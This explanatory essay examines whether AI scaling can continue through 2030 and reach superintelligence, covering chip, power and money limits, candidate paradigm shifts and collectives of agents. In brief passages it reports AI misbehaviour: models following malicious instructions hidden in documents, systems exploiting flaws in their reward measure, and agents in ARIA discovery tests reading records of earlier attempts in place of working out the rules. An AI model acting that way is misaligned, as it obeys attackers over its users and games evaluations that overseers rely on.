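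Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its most advanced logic. Makers of phones and personal computers use much of the remaining logic, and AI companies can outbid them. Going from 12% to the whole supply would be roughly an eightfold increase, enough for about three years if AI's use of logic doubled every year, and longer if factories expanded. There is no such reserve of high-bandwidth memory, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of its three main makers.

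Chips can calculate much faster than they can read data from memory. Nvidia's H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, but it reads only about 3.4 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory, or one byte for about every 600 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and at this precision each parameter occupies one byte. The chip therefore has to work on about 300 tokens at once to use its full arithmetic speed. It can do that by serving hundreds of users together, but in a single chain of reasoning each token depends on the one before, so faster arithmetic alone does little to make one agent think faster.

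Large models are also spread across many chips, which have to exchange results. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data could eventually take more time than calculating, so each additional chip would add less. Designers have recently kept ahead of this problem. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, taking memory and communication between chips into account, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

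The last limit in the table arises because networks train in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can start. More chips let a developer process more text per step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the result. After that only faster steps help, and the time signals take to pass through the network's layers and between chips limits how fast a step can be. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for this limit is 15 times the size of the training run it considers feasible by 2030, so other limits will probably matter sooner.

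### Power

Epoch AI's 2024 power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train on chips with a total power capacity of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. A later Epoch AI study puts the largest runs in 2030 at 4 to 16 gigawatts.

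According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the largest US power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts. US AI data centres could need a total of 100 gigawatts by 2030, not much less than the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used on average in 2025.

Ostrovsky still thinks the United States will probably manage, because electricity costs little compared with the chips that use it. Companies can build gas turbines on site, as xAI did when it opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. They can also link several sites by fibre-optic cable and train one model across all of them. Data centres could also partly shut down when other demand peaks. Giving up 0.25% of their annual consumption this way would make room for another 76 gigawatts on the existing grid, but the technical problems are considerable.

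The argument is stronger on cost than on construction time. Epoch AI says Meta's Hyperion data centre, at over 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years to build, so a company that wants such a site in 2030 must already have started. Construction has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of about 2.3-fold a year, which is within the range that the forecast for 2030 requires.

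### Money

Enough money would ease most of these shortages. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October 2026, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Tom's Hardware and Fortune put capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion in 2025 and up to $740 billion in 2026. That would be 1.8-fold growth, well below the 2.5-fold a year that Genewein and colleagues give for AI hardware over the past decade. Analysts expect growth to slow much further. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the largest cloud companies levelling off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

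These companies can no longer fund all their spending from their current business. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the five companies' capital spending was growing by 70% a year and their cash from operations by 23%. If those trends continued, the group's capital spending would exceed its cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet and Meta would not reach that point until 2027.

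Alphabet had its first cash burn on record in the second quarter of 2026 (Reuters, 2026, *Alphabet’s cash burn raises alarm for Big Tech as AI spending climbs*), with free cash flow of minus $5.85 billion (Montti, 2026, *Alphabet Q2 Earnings Show $5.85 Billion Negative Free Cash Flow*). Meta's free cash flow turned negative the next quarter (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). By the end of October, the five companies' combined spending exceeded the cash from their operations (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From*). They are still profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But they have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new shares, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion in equity.

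Investors have been willing to lend so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees most of the loan for them. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, but The Information describes capital as already the main bottleneck.

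The Anthropic loans favour Epoch AI's view for the near term. But if demand for AI fell, the suppliers that guarantee the loans, such as Broadcom, would lose sales just as they had to pay out on the guarantees.

The size of the economy is a firmer limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, which is almost 1% of world output and equivalent to 3% of US output. The table projects this spending forward at 2.5-fold and 1.7-fold growth a year and compares it with a world economy held at roughly its present $120 trillion.

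| Year | Spending at 2.5× | Share of world output | Spending at 1.7× | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2027 | $2.5 trillion | 2% | $1.7 trillion | 1.4% |
| 2028 | $6.3 trillion | 5% | $2.9 trillion | 2.4% |
| 2029 | $16 trillion | 13% | $4.9 trillion | 4% |
| 2030 | $39 trillion | 33% | $8.4 trillion | 7% |
| 2031 | $98 trillion | 81% | $14 trillion | 12% |

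If AI spending kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the whole US economy in 2030 and the world economy in 2032. The world invests only about a quarter of its output, including in houses, roads and factories, so growth in AI spending would have to slow before 2030, and probably by 2028. Faster economic growth would not delay this much. Even if AI made the world economy grow by 30% a year, AI spending would reach 22% of world output in 2031.

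The leading laboratories could keep growing somewhat longer by taking a larger share of the world's compute. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if total spending more than doubled every year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that this was quadrupling annually. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $640 billion a year, approaching what the largest cloud companies together are spending in 2026.

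### If spending stops growing

Even if spending stayed flat, developers would still buy new chips every year, and the chips would keep improving. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop abruptly in 2029, even if compute growth slows by then. By Genewein and colleagues' estimate, the cost of a given AI task would also keep falling by a factor of about four each year, or about a million over ten years.

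Genewein and colleagues call the result "cognitive industrialization". Work that AI can already do, such as translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, would become a cheap commodity even if AI gained no new abilities.

Buyers might not get the full benefit of cheaper AI. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. In contests such as cyber-defence, both sides may also respond to lower prices by using more AI.

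The millionfold figure depends heavily on algorithms continuing to improve. If hardware improved 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, the cost would still fall about 800,000-fold in ten years. If algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would fall only about 3,300-fold. A freeze in spending could slow progress in algorithms, because finding better ones takes experiments that need compute.

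The rate of improvement strongly affects whether scaling could lead to superintelligence. Suppose a company can afford to run just one human-level system when its budget stops growing. Ten years later, the same budget would run about a million of them with fourfold yearly improvement, but only 3,300 at the slower rate. A superintelligence has to outperform tens of thousands of experts, whom a million systems would far outnumber but 3,300 would not, though a faster or better-coordinated group might not need to match the experts in number.

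## New paradigms: what present AI may lack

A better basic design could get more out of the same chips, or give AI abilities that the present design would lack at any size. Either would make the limits on data, power and money less important. How much AI needs such a design depends on which abilities today's systems lack and whether developers can add them.

### The present design

To build a leading model, developers first pretrain a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all language models, to predict text. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Before release they freeze its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The released model can reason at length, look things up and run other programs, but nothing it does changes the weights.

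Whatever a model learns on the job therefore exists only in its context (the text it is reading) or in notes that it saves. Context is limited, partly because a standard transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this recipe is not enough for human-level AI. They list much longer memory, learning after release and robust decision-making among the missing ingredients. Many researchers are trying to add these to existing models, for instance with systems that search an external store of documents, or with designs such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Genewein and colleagues call such additions evolutions of the present paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as a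 completely new architecture or training method.

The boundary between the present paradigm and a new one is unclear. The report gives explicit world models as an example of a possible shift, but also mentions agents based on world models as active research within the present paradigm. A more practical test is whether developers could add the new feature to their existing models or would need to start from scratch.

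### The last shift

The transformer itself passed that test in 2017. Before then, most language models were recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, so a detail from early in a long text can be lost over thousands of updates. A transformer keeps a record of every token in its context and learns which ones to use. It can also process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits modern chips.

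*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to work out how much this one change contributed. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main improvements of that period. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but combining all the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

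Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage keeps growing. With the measured exponent of about 0.093, lowering a transformer's error above the floor from 3.4 to 2.5 takes about 27 times as much compute, while an LSTM needs about 100 times as much. The transformer's compute advantage therefore grows from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. Extending the curves gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 training budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets.

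The researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. Because individual gains multiply, they compared them on a logarithmic scale, on which the transformer contributed 72% of the total. Another 16% came from Chinchilla's finding that developers should increase data along with model size. The other improvements they included combined for a factor of only 2.6.

These shares are uncertain because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and small errors in the exponents would greatly change the figure of 352. LSTMs might also have done better with as much tuning as transformers have received. Genewein and colleagues disagree and attribute most of the historical gains to many small changes. The disagreement is partly about dates and data. Patel and Han found large gains from better training text after 2019, when the transformer was already in use,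 and Gundlach and colleagues did not test data.

If the scale effect is real, it matters more than the exact shares. A transformer trained on a 2012 budget would have been only modestly better than an LSTM. The transformer became so valuable because compute kept growing, which suggests that a future shift might also need a great deal of compute to produce large gains.

### Learning after release

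The most widely discussed gap is continual learning. A new employee improves for months, while a model with frozen weights starts each task with the same abilities and perhaps some notes. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Patel adds that with continual learning, a model whose copies did every kind of job and pooled what they learned might become something like a superintelligence without any further advance in algorithms.

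The obvious method is to keep training the model on its new experience. But the same weights store many different abilities, so a change that helps with a new task can damage old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) reduced it by adding a penalty to the error on the new task:

L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is one of the network's weights and θ_i* is its value after the old task. F_i estimates how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Training can then freely change the weights that the old task hardly uses. As tasks accumulate, fewer such weights remain.

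Later experiments have made progress on this problem in language models but have not solved it. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger and colleagues had a model write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Without access to the passage, the model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when the researchers made many successive updates, the model got worse on earlier passages. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in the same year that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on examples, because it changes the model's behaviour less.

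Continual learning looks more like an addition to the current paradigm than a new one, since all these methods start from an ordinary pretrained model. Its effect could be unusually large for an addition, because experience from millions of users would become training data.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next, and usually what would happen if an agent took a particular action. An agent can use it to compare many plans before acting, then carry out the one with the best predicted result. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to found a company based on this idea, argues that language models can't learn enough about the physical world from text. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two million bytes a second through the eyes. The total is more than 10^14 bytes, about as much data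 as the largest text collections contain.

Most of those bytes are repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much the child learns from them. LeCun's proposed design therefore predicts an abstract summary of the next scene rather than every pixel. A model that tries to predict every pixel will use most of its capacity on details nobody can predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

Meta tested the idea on robots with V-JEPA 2 (2025). It trained the model on over a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The model could then plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen, with success rates of 65% to 80%. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a world model of the game Minecraft from recorded play and practised only inside that model. It became the first agent to obtain diamonds without practising in the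 game. Obtaining diamonds can take over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred.

These are real advances in learning from little direct experience, but the systems behind them are far less capable than language models in reasoning or science. Large models may also form adequate world models without a special design, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether one is needed. World models seem most likely to be essential for robots, and it is less clear that superhuman research in mathematics or software requires them.

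### Learning mainly from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that an AI that learns by imitating people will not get far beyond what people know. They propose agents that would act over months or years and learn from measurable results, such as a student's exam scores or a material's strength. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

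DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) provided some of the best early evidence for this approach in language models. DeepSeek trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using no human examples of reasoning. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned how much of such gains is new ability. They found that, given enough attempts, the original pretrained models solved at least as many problems as the versions trained with reinforcement learning. On that evidence, reinforcement learning had mainly made existing abilities more reliable.

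That finding may not apply now that developers use much more reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero and its successors still learned from human text first, so they don't test Silver and Sutton's proposal in its strongest form. Experience is also slow to collect where results take years, as in education or medicine. And a system that learns only from a measurable result will exploit any flaw in the measurement.

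### Different hardware and learning rules

Genewein and colleagues mention more radical possibilities, including analogue computing and chips that imitate the brain. The human brain uses about 20 watts, and its neurons mostly send signals only when they have something to transmit. SpikingBrain (2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, applies this sparse signalling to language models, with about 69% of its units inactive on average. Its developers converted an existing transformer and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, so it depends on the present paradigm. A chip that used a hundredth of the energy would greatly relax the limits on scaling, but it might not give a model any ability that a larger data centre could not.

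A new learning rule could matter more. Almost all training now relies on backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Xin Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned models with billions of parameters by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that scored well. This showed that the method works at a useful scale, but again only on models already trained with backpropagation.

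### The abstraction barrier

A more basic objection to the present paradigm is that it may never produce new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. People took centuries to form concepts such as force and energy from raw experience, whereas language models receive them ready-made in text. If models can only recombine existing concepts, they will surpass people only in speed and memory, and no single system will go far beyond human understanding.

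*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that computation is a description that depends on an experiencing "mapmaker". A computer's voltages vary continuously, and somebody has to decide which of them count as a 0 and which as a 1. Lerchner concludes that a system consisting only of computation can't be its own mapmaker.

Lerchner's argument is weak support for a limit on intelligence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends Lerchner, stresses that the argument is mainly about whether machines can be conscious. The argument limits what a machine can discover only if forming a useful new concept requires conscious experience, and Lerchner's point about voltages gives no independent reason to believe that. A network could divide its data into categories that improve its predictions whether or not it experiences anything.

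There is evidence that some networks form new concepts. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, and Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) found concepts in it that human players lacked. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how they then taught those concepts to grandmasters. AlphaZero had no human concepts of strategy to recombine, but it formed its new concepts within a game that people had defined.

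Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity, which help show where the remaining disagreement lies. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an existing set of rules, as AlphaGo did with a famous move that surprised experts. Transformative creativity changes the rules themselves, as quantum theory did. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) similarly argues that new basic concepts do more than summarise known patterns because they make new thoughts possible. Genewein and colleagues consider AI's achievements mostly combinational and exploratory.

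Melanie Mitchell judged in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the AI of the time almost entirely lacked the ability to form humanlike concepts. Few people would say that of current models, but transformative creativity is a much higher standard than forming such concepts.

If AI has to form concepts from raw data, progress may slow to the speed of experiments. A system could propose a thousand theories of ageing in an hour, but testing their predictions about lifespan in mice would still take years.

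### A model from 1911

DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, also at DeepMind, explains why this might be especially hard. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction infers a rule from many cases, deduction works out what a rule implies, and abduction invents an explanation. Einstein had too few observations to find general relativity by induction, and couldn't deduce its starting assumptions because deduction has to start from them. Zahavy considers language models "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump that was needed.

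That conclusion seems too strong. A language model can easily propose explanations, but proposing good ones and recognising them is difficult. Einstein also had more to go on than a few measurements. A new theory of gravity had to agree with special relativity, reduce to Newton's laws in ordinary conditions and explain why all objects fall at the same rate. Such conditions narrow a search considerably, and checking whether a theory meets them is partly deduction.

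Several groups have trained models on old texts. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes one such model, Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, which was trained only on text from before 1900. Hla gave it clues such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly failed. It tended to imitate the language of old physics without much grasp of how the phenomena were related.

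In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens from before 1931. They tested whether, after seeing a few examples, it could write programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years later. Its correct answers were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, the model received a function that encoded a message and wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus.

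Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, show that such models are far from a fair test. Their model has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. It answered 43.3% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model got 77.4%. On a harder set it got 27.9%, barely better than guessing. Their whole collection contains 54 billion tokens, only 0.13% of them from scientific papers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 300 times as many.

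Later information also leaks into the training data, for example through modern library stamps and editors' notes in scans of old books. The model talkie could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and, according to 张, could even answer some questions about the 1950s. An apparent discovery could therefore come from leaked information. The clues given to the model are also a problem, because asking about the photoelectric effect already tells it which oddity deserves an explanation.

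Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be years behind the leading systems. If it failed to rediscover relativity, we would learn little about those systems, because a modern model of the same ability couldn't rediscover it either. The test will become informative only if someone finds a way to train a much stronger model on so little text.

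Tests in invented worlds avoid these problems because they don't depend on having enough old text or on keeping later physics out of it. ARIA (2026), Britain's agency for ambitious research, describes tests in which AI agents have to discover the rules of hidden simulations. But some early agents looked through records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules, so these tests still need careful isolation.

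### The mathematics of 2026

While these small models struggled with old physics, the largest ones were solving famous problems in mathematics. 张 reports that in May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this a genuine conceptual advance, because the system introduced some small new abstractions and did not just search by brute force. The refutation built mainly on ideas already in the literature.

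Much larger results followed. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. In November a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers.

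*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof that a computer can check.

djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the post found no support for the idea that AI mainly searches for counterexamples.

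These results rule out a strong version of the abstraction barrier, in which AI can only repeat familiar arguments faster. Mathematicians had worked on some of the problems for more than a century with access to the same literature. Either the models formed ideas that nobody had written down, or people had greatly underestimated how much could be achieved by combining existing ideas. Either would be enough for superhuman research in mathematics.

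A weaker version of the barrier remains. People had chosen and precisely stated these problems, and the rules of logic determined what counted as a solution. Nobody had to decide what was worth explaining or run an experiment. A formal proof also shows only that a result is correct, not that the ideas behind it are new. It would be better evidence of new concepts if mathematicians adopted definitions from AI proofs and used them for other problems, but it could take years to find out whether they do.

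### Can prediction find everything?

A theoretical argument suggests that the present paradigm has no such barrier. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, universal induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far. Its probability for a sequence x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. Shorter programs count for more, and each new observation eliminates the programs that predicted something else.

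Suppose a program of K bits describes the true source of the data. That source has a weight of at least 2^(−K) in the mixture, so M gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the source gives it. Taking logarithms shows that M's total loss exceeds that of a perfect predictor by at most K bits, however long the sequence. If K is 10,000, the excess over a million tokens averages at most 0.01 bits per token. The method needs no human concepts, and it will find an idea nobody has had if the shortest description of the data involves one.

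Pretraining also minimises the loss on a wide variety of sequences. Genewein and colleagues explain that a large enough network, trained on data from enough different sources, could in principle approach universal induction. Such a predictor can also do most of the work of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible intelligence score, leaving planning to be added. On this view, the present paradigm could lead to superintelligence without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier.

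This argument is incomplete because it assumes that the network is large enough and that training finds the best solution, and real developers can guarantee neither. For example, Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. It produced a different wrong law for each planetary system, even though one short formula would have covered them all.

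The training data are a separate problem. The best possible predictor of physics papers from 1900 would reproduce the mistakes physicists made at the time. It might have enough information to correct them, but its training would not reward it for doing so. Predicting decisions also differs from making them, and records of other people's decisions often omit what those people knew. Language models tend to follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, and Genewein and colleagues mention that this may be unavoidable even for optimal predictors, because they have to adapt quickly when their input changes.

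The theory therefore gives a reason to doubt claims that prediction can never lead to new concepts. It gives no estimate of how much compute or data that would take, and a paradigm shift could reduce the requirement from an infeasible amount to a feasible one.

### Forecasting the next shift

Paradigm shifts are too rare to forecast by extending a trend, as can be done with scaling. If the transformer was the only true shift between 2012 and 2023, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every two years to one every 430 years. Even this wide range assumes that shifts occur at a constant rate. Genewein and colleagues expect them to be more likely when progress with the present approach plateaus, because more researchers would then look for alternatives.

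Past gains in efficiency don't help much in predicting the next paradigm either. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of growing transformers that use the "mixture of experts" design with two older designs. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold. All the growth in the first comparison comes from using more compute with the same design, even though it looks like steady algorithmic progress. Someone who extended that trend would only be predicting further benefits from the shift to transformers.

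A new shift might also be hard to recognise at first. In small experiments, the transformer's advantage was less than a tenth of what it seems to have become at 2023 compute budgets, and a future design could do worse than existing ones until developers scaled it up. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly a new design improves with compute, as well as how well it performs at one size. That takes several training runs for each candidate, and the laboratories with enough compute to do this thoroughly often keep the results secret.

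## Collectives: how many human-level agents could exceed any one of them

Suppose no new paradigm arrives and single AI systems stop improving at about human level, while developers keep adding compute and making existing systems cheaper to run. Developers could then run many more agents each year (models that work on a task by taking actions such as searching the web or running programs). None of these agents would be a superintelligence, but a large enough group might outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts.

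### How fast the number of agents could grow

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the AI "population" can grow about 25-fold a year. They multiply the growth in compute available for running models, about 2.5-fold a year, by the gain in how efficiently a model of a given ability runs, about tenfold a year.

One example starts with 100,000 AI researchers, each as good as a human expert. The world has about 10 million human researchers. If the number of AI researchers grew 25-fold each year, they would outnumber human researchers after 17 months and all 8 billion people after three and a half years.

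The tenfold gain in efficiency is the weaker part of the estimate because it rests largely on prices. The price of matching GPT-3.5, for example, fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens in under three years, partly because of competition between sellers. The table shows how long the same 100,000 agents would take to reach each number, so it also uses Genewein and colleagues' lower figure, a fourfold yearly fall in compute cost, and Forethought's conservative scenario of fivefold growth in total AI research effort.

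| Growth per year | Basis | Years to 10 million | Years to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25× | Forethought's main estimate | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10× | Cost falls fourfold, spending grows 2.5-fold | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 5× | Forethought's conservative scenario | 2.9 | 7.0 |
| 4× | Cost falls fourfold, spending stays flat | 3.3 | 8.1 |

The number of human researchers grows by only about 4% a year. Their total research effort grows faster, because they get more done as their computers improve. But it grows far less than fourfold a year, so the AI population would overtake it even in the slowest case.

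The agents' starting ability matters more than the growth rate. An AGI in the sense used here matches the median person, and a million untrained people of median ability would not prove a difficult theorem. Forethought's example instead begins with agents that already match experts. Even then, having many experts is only useful if the group can do something its members can't do alone.

### Attempts, votes and divided work

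The simplest way for a group to do better than any one member is for every member to try the same problem. If each agent has a 1% chance of solving it and 500 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or over 99%. If each agent's chance were 1 in 10,000, the group would need 50,000 agents to do equally well.

A checker then has to pick out the right answer, and even a good one may not do so reliably. If 500 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, about five will be correct. A checker that accepts every correct answer and just 1% of the incorrect ones will accept about five of each, so about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

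Without a checker, agents can vote. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 60% of the time. A majority of 101 independent agents will be right about 98% of the time, and larger groups get closer to certainty. (If each agent is right less than half the time, the majority gets worse as the group grows.)

The problem is independence. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, the group is worth fewer voters than it has members:

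n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 101 voters and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 101/21, or about five. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority only 68% of the time. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is five here.

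Agents can also divide a task into parts. The limit here is the share of the work that can't be split, as the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967. If that share is s, then n agents can work faster than one by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Suppose a project takes one agent 100 days and 5% of it can't be split. Twenty agents could finish in just under ten days. A thousand agents would need about 5.1 days, because the part that can't be split still takes five. No number of agents could finish the project more than 20 times as fast as one agent.

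Few real projects divide neatly into work that can be split among agents and work that can't. In *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, Chai (2026) represents a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when certain earlier steps are finished. The longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time for the task. Before anyone pays for a real run, Chai simulates these networks to estimate which team structure will work best.

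Communication also adds overhead. Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to talk, and a thousand form about 500,000. Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next, and they compound over many steps just as they do for a single model. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a six-step purchasing task that succeeds only 53% of the time if each step works 90% of the time. A team improves on this only if its members catch each other's mistakes.

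Division of labour can still improve quality as well as speed. Cursor, which makes programming tools, uses some agents only to plan and others only to carry out the plans. The planner's context never fills up with details of the code, and each worker can use its whole context for one narrow piece. Cursor suspects that this separation matters more than working in parallel, which would explain why even small teams can benefit.

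### Managers and markets

Someone or something has to decide which agent does what. Large human organisations use layers of managers, partly because one person can talk to only a few others. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could be much more centralised, because agents can communicate very quickly. An AI chief executive might be able to talk to every agent it manages. Agents that were copies of one system might also share the same goals, which a company can't expect of its staff.

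A central manager still has limits. If a thousand agents each send a report of a thousand tokens every hour, the manager has to read a million tokens an hour and remember how they fit together. It could delegate some of the reading, but that would bring back layers of management.

Markets are the main alternative. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect all the knowledge scattered across a society, and that prices let people act on each other's knowledge without having it. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that superintelligent abilities could come from a growing collection of specialised AI services instead of one general agent. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe "virtual agent economies", in which agents coordinate through devices such as auctions and price signals. Genewein and colleagues think superintelligence could emerge from such an economy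 without anyone designing it or any participant understanding the whole.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a small market of this kind. At each step of a task, the agents that consider themselves relevant bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that won the previous step, then acts and keeps any reward. Suppose three agents win successive steps with bids of 3, 5 and 6, and the third earns a reward of 10. The first pays 3 and receives 5, the second pays 5 and receives 6, and the third pays 6 and receives 10. All three profit, although only the third earned the reward directly. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and creates modified copies of rich ones.

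The agents all used the same underlying model and differed only in their instructions. In one test, on mathematics problems, each agent could write only short outputs. Training raised the market's score from 15.9% to an average of 43.9%, and to 57.0% in the best run. The same model working alone without restrictions had a published score of 51.9%, so the market did not reliably beat it. In another test, on questions about company finances, each agent had only one of the four tools. The market scored 60%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools and 50% for a group that debated its answers.

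This shows that payments can teach limited agents to work together without a manager, but it gives little idea of how a market with millions of participants would behave. Such a market would also need reliable information about what each agent can do and whether it has done its work. Ding and Wang compare a market without this information to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay full price for a good one.

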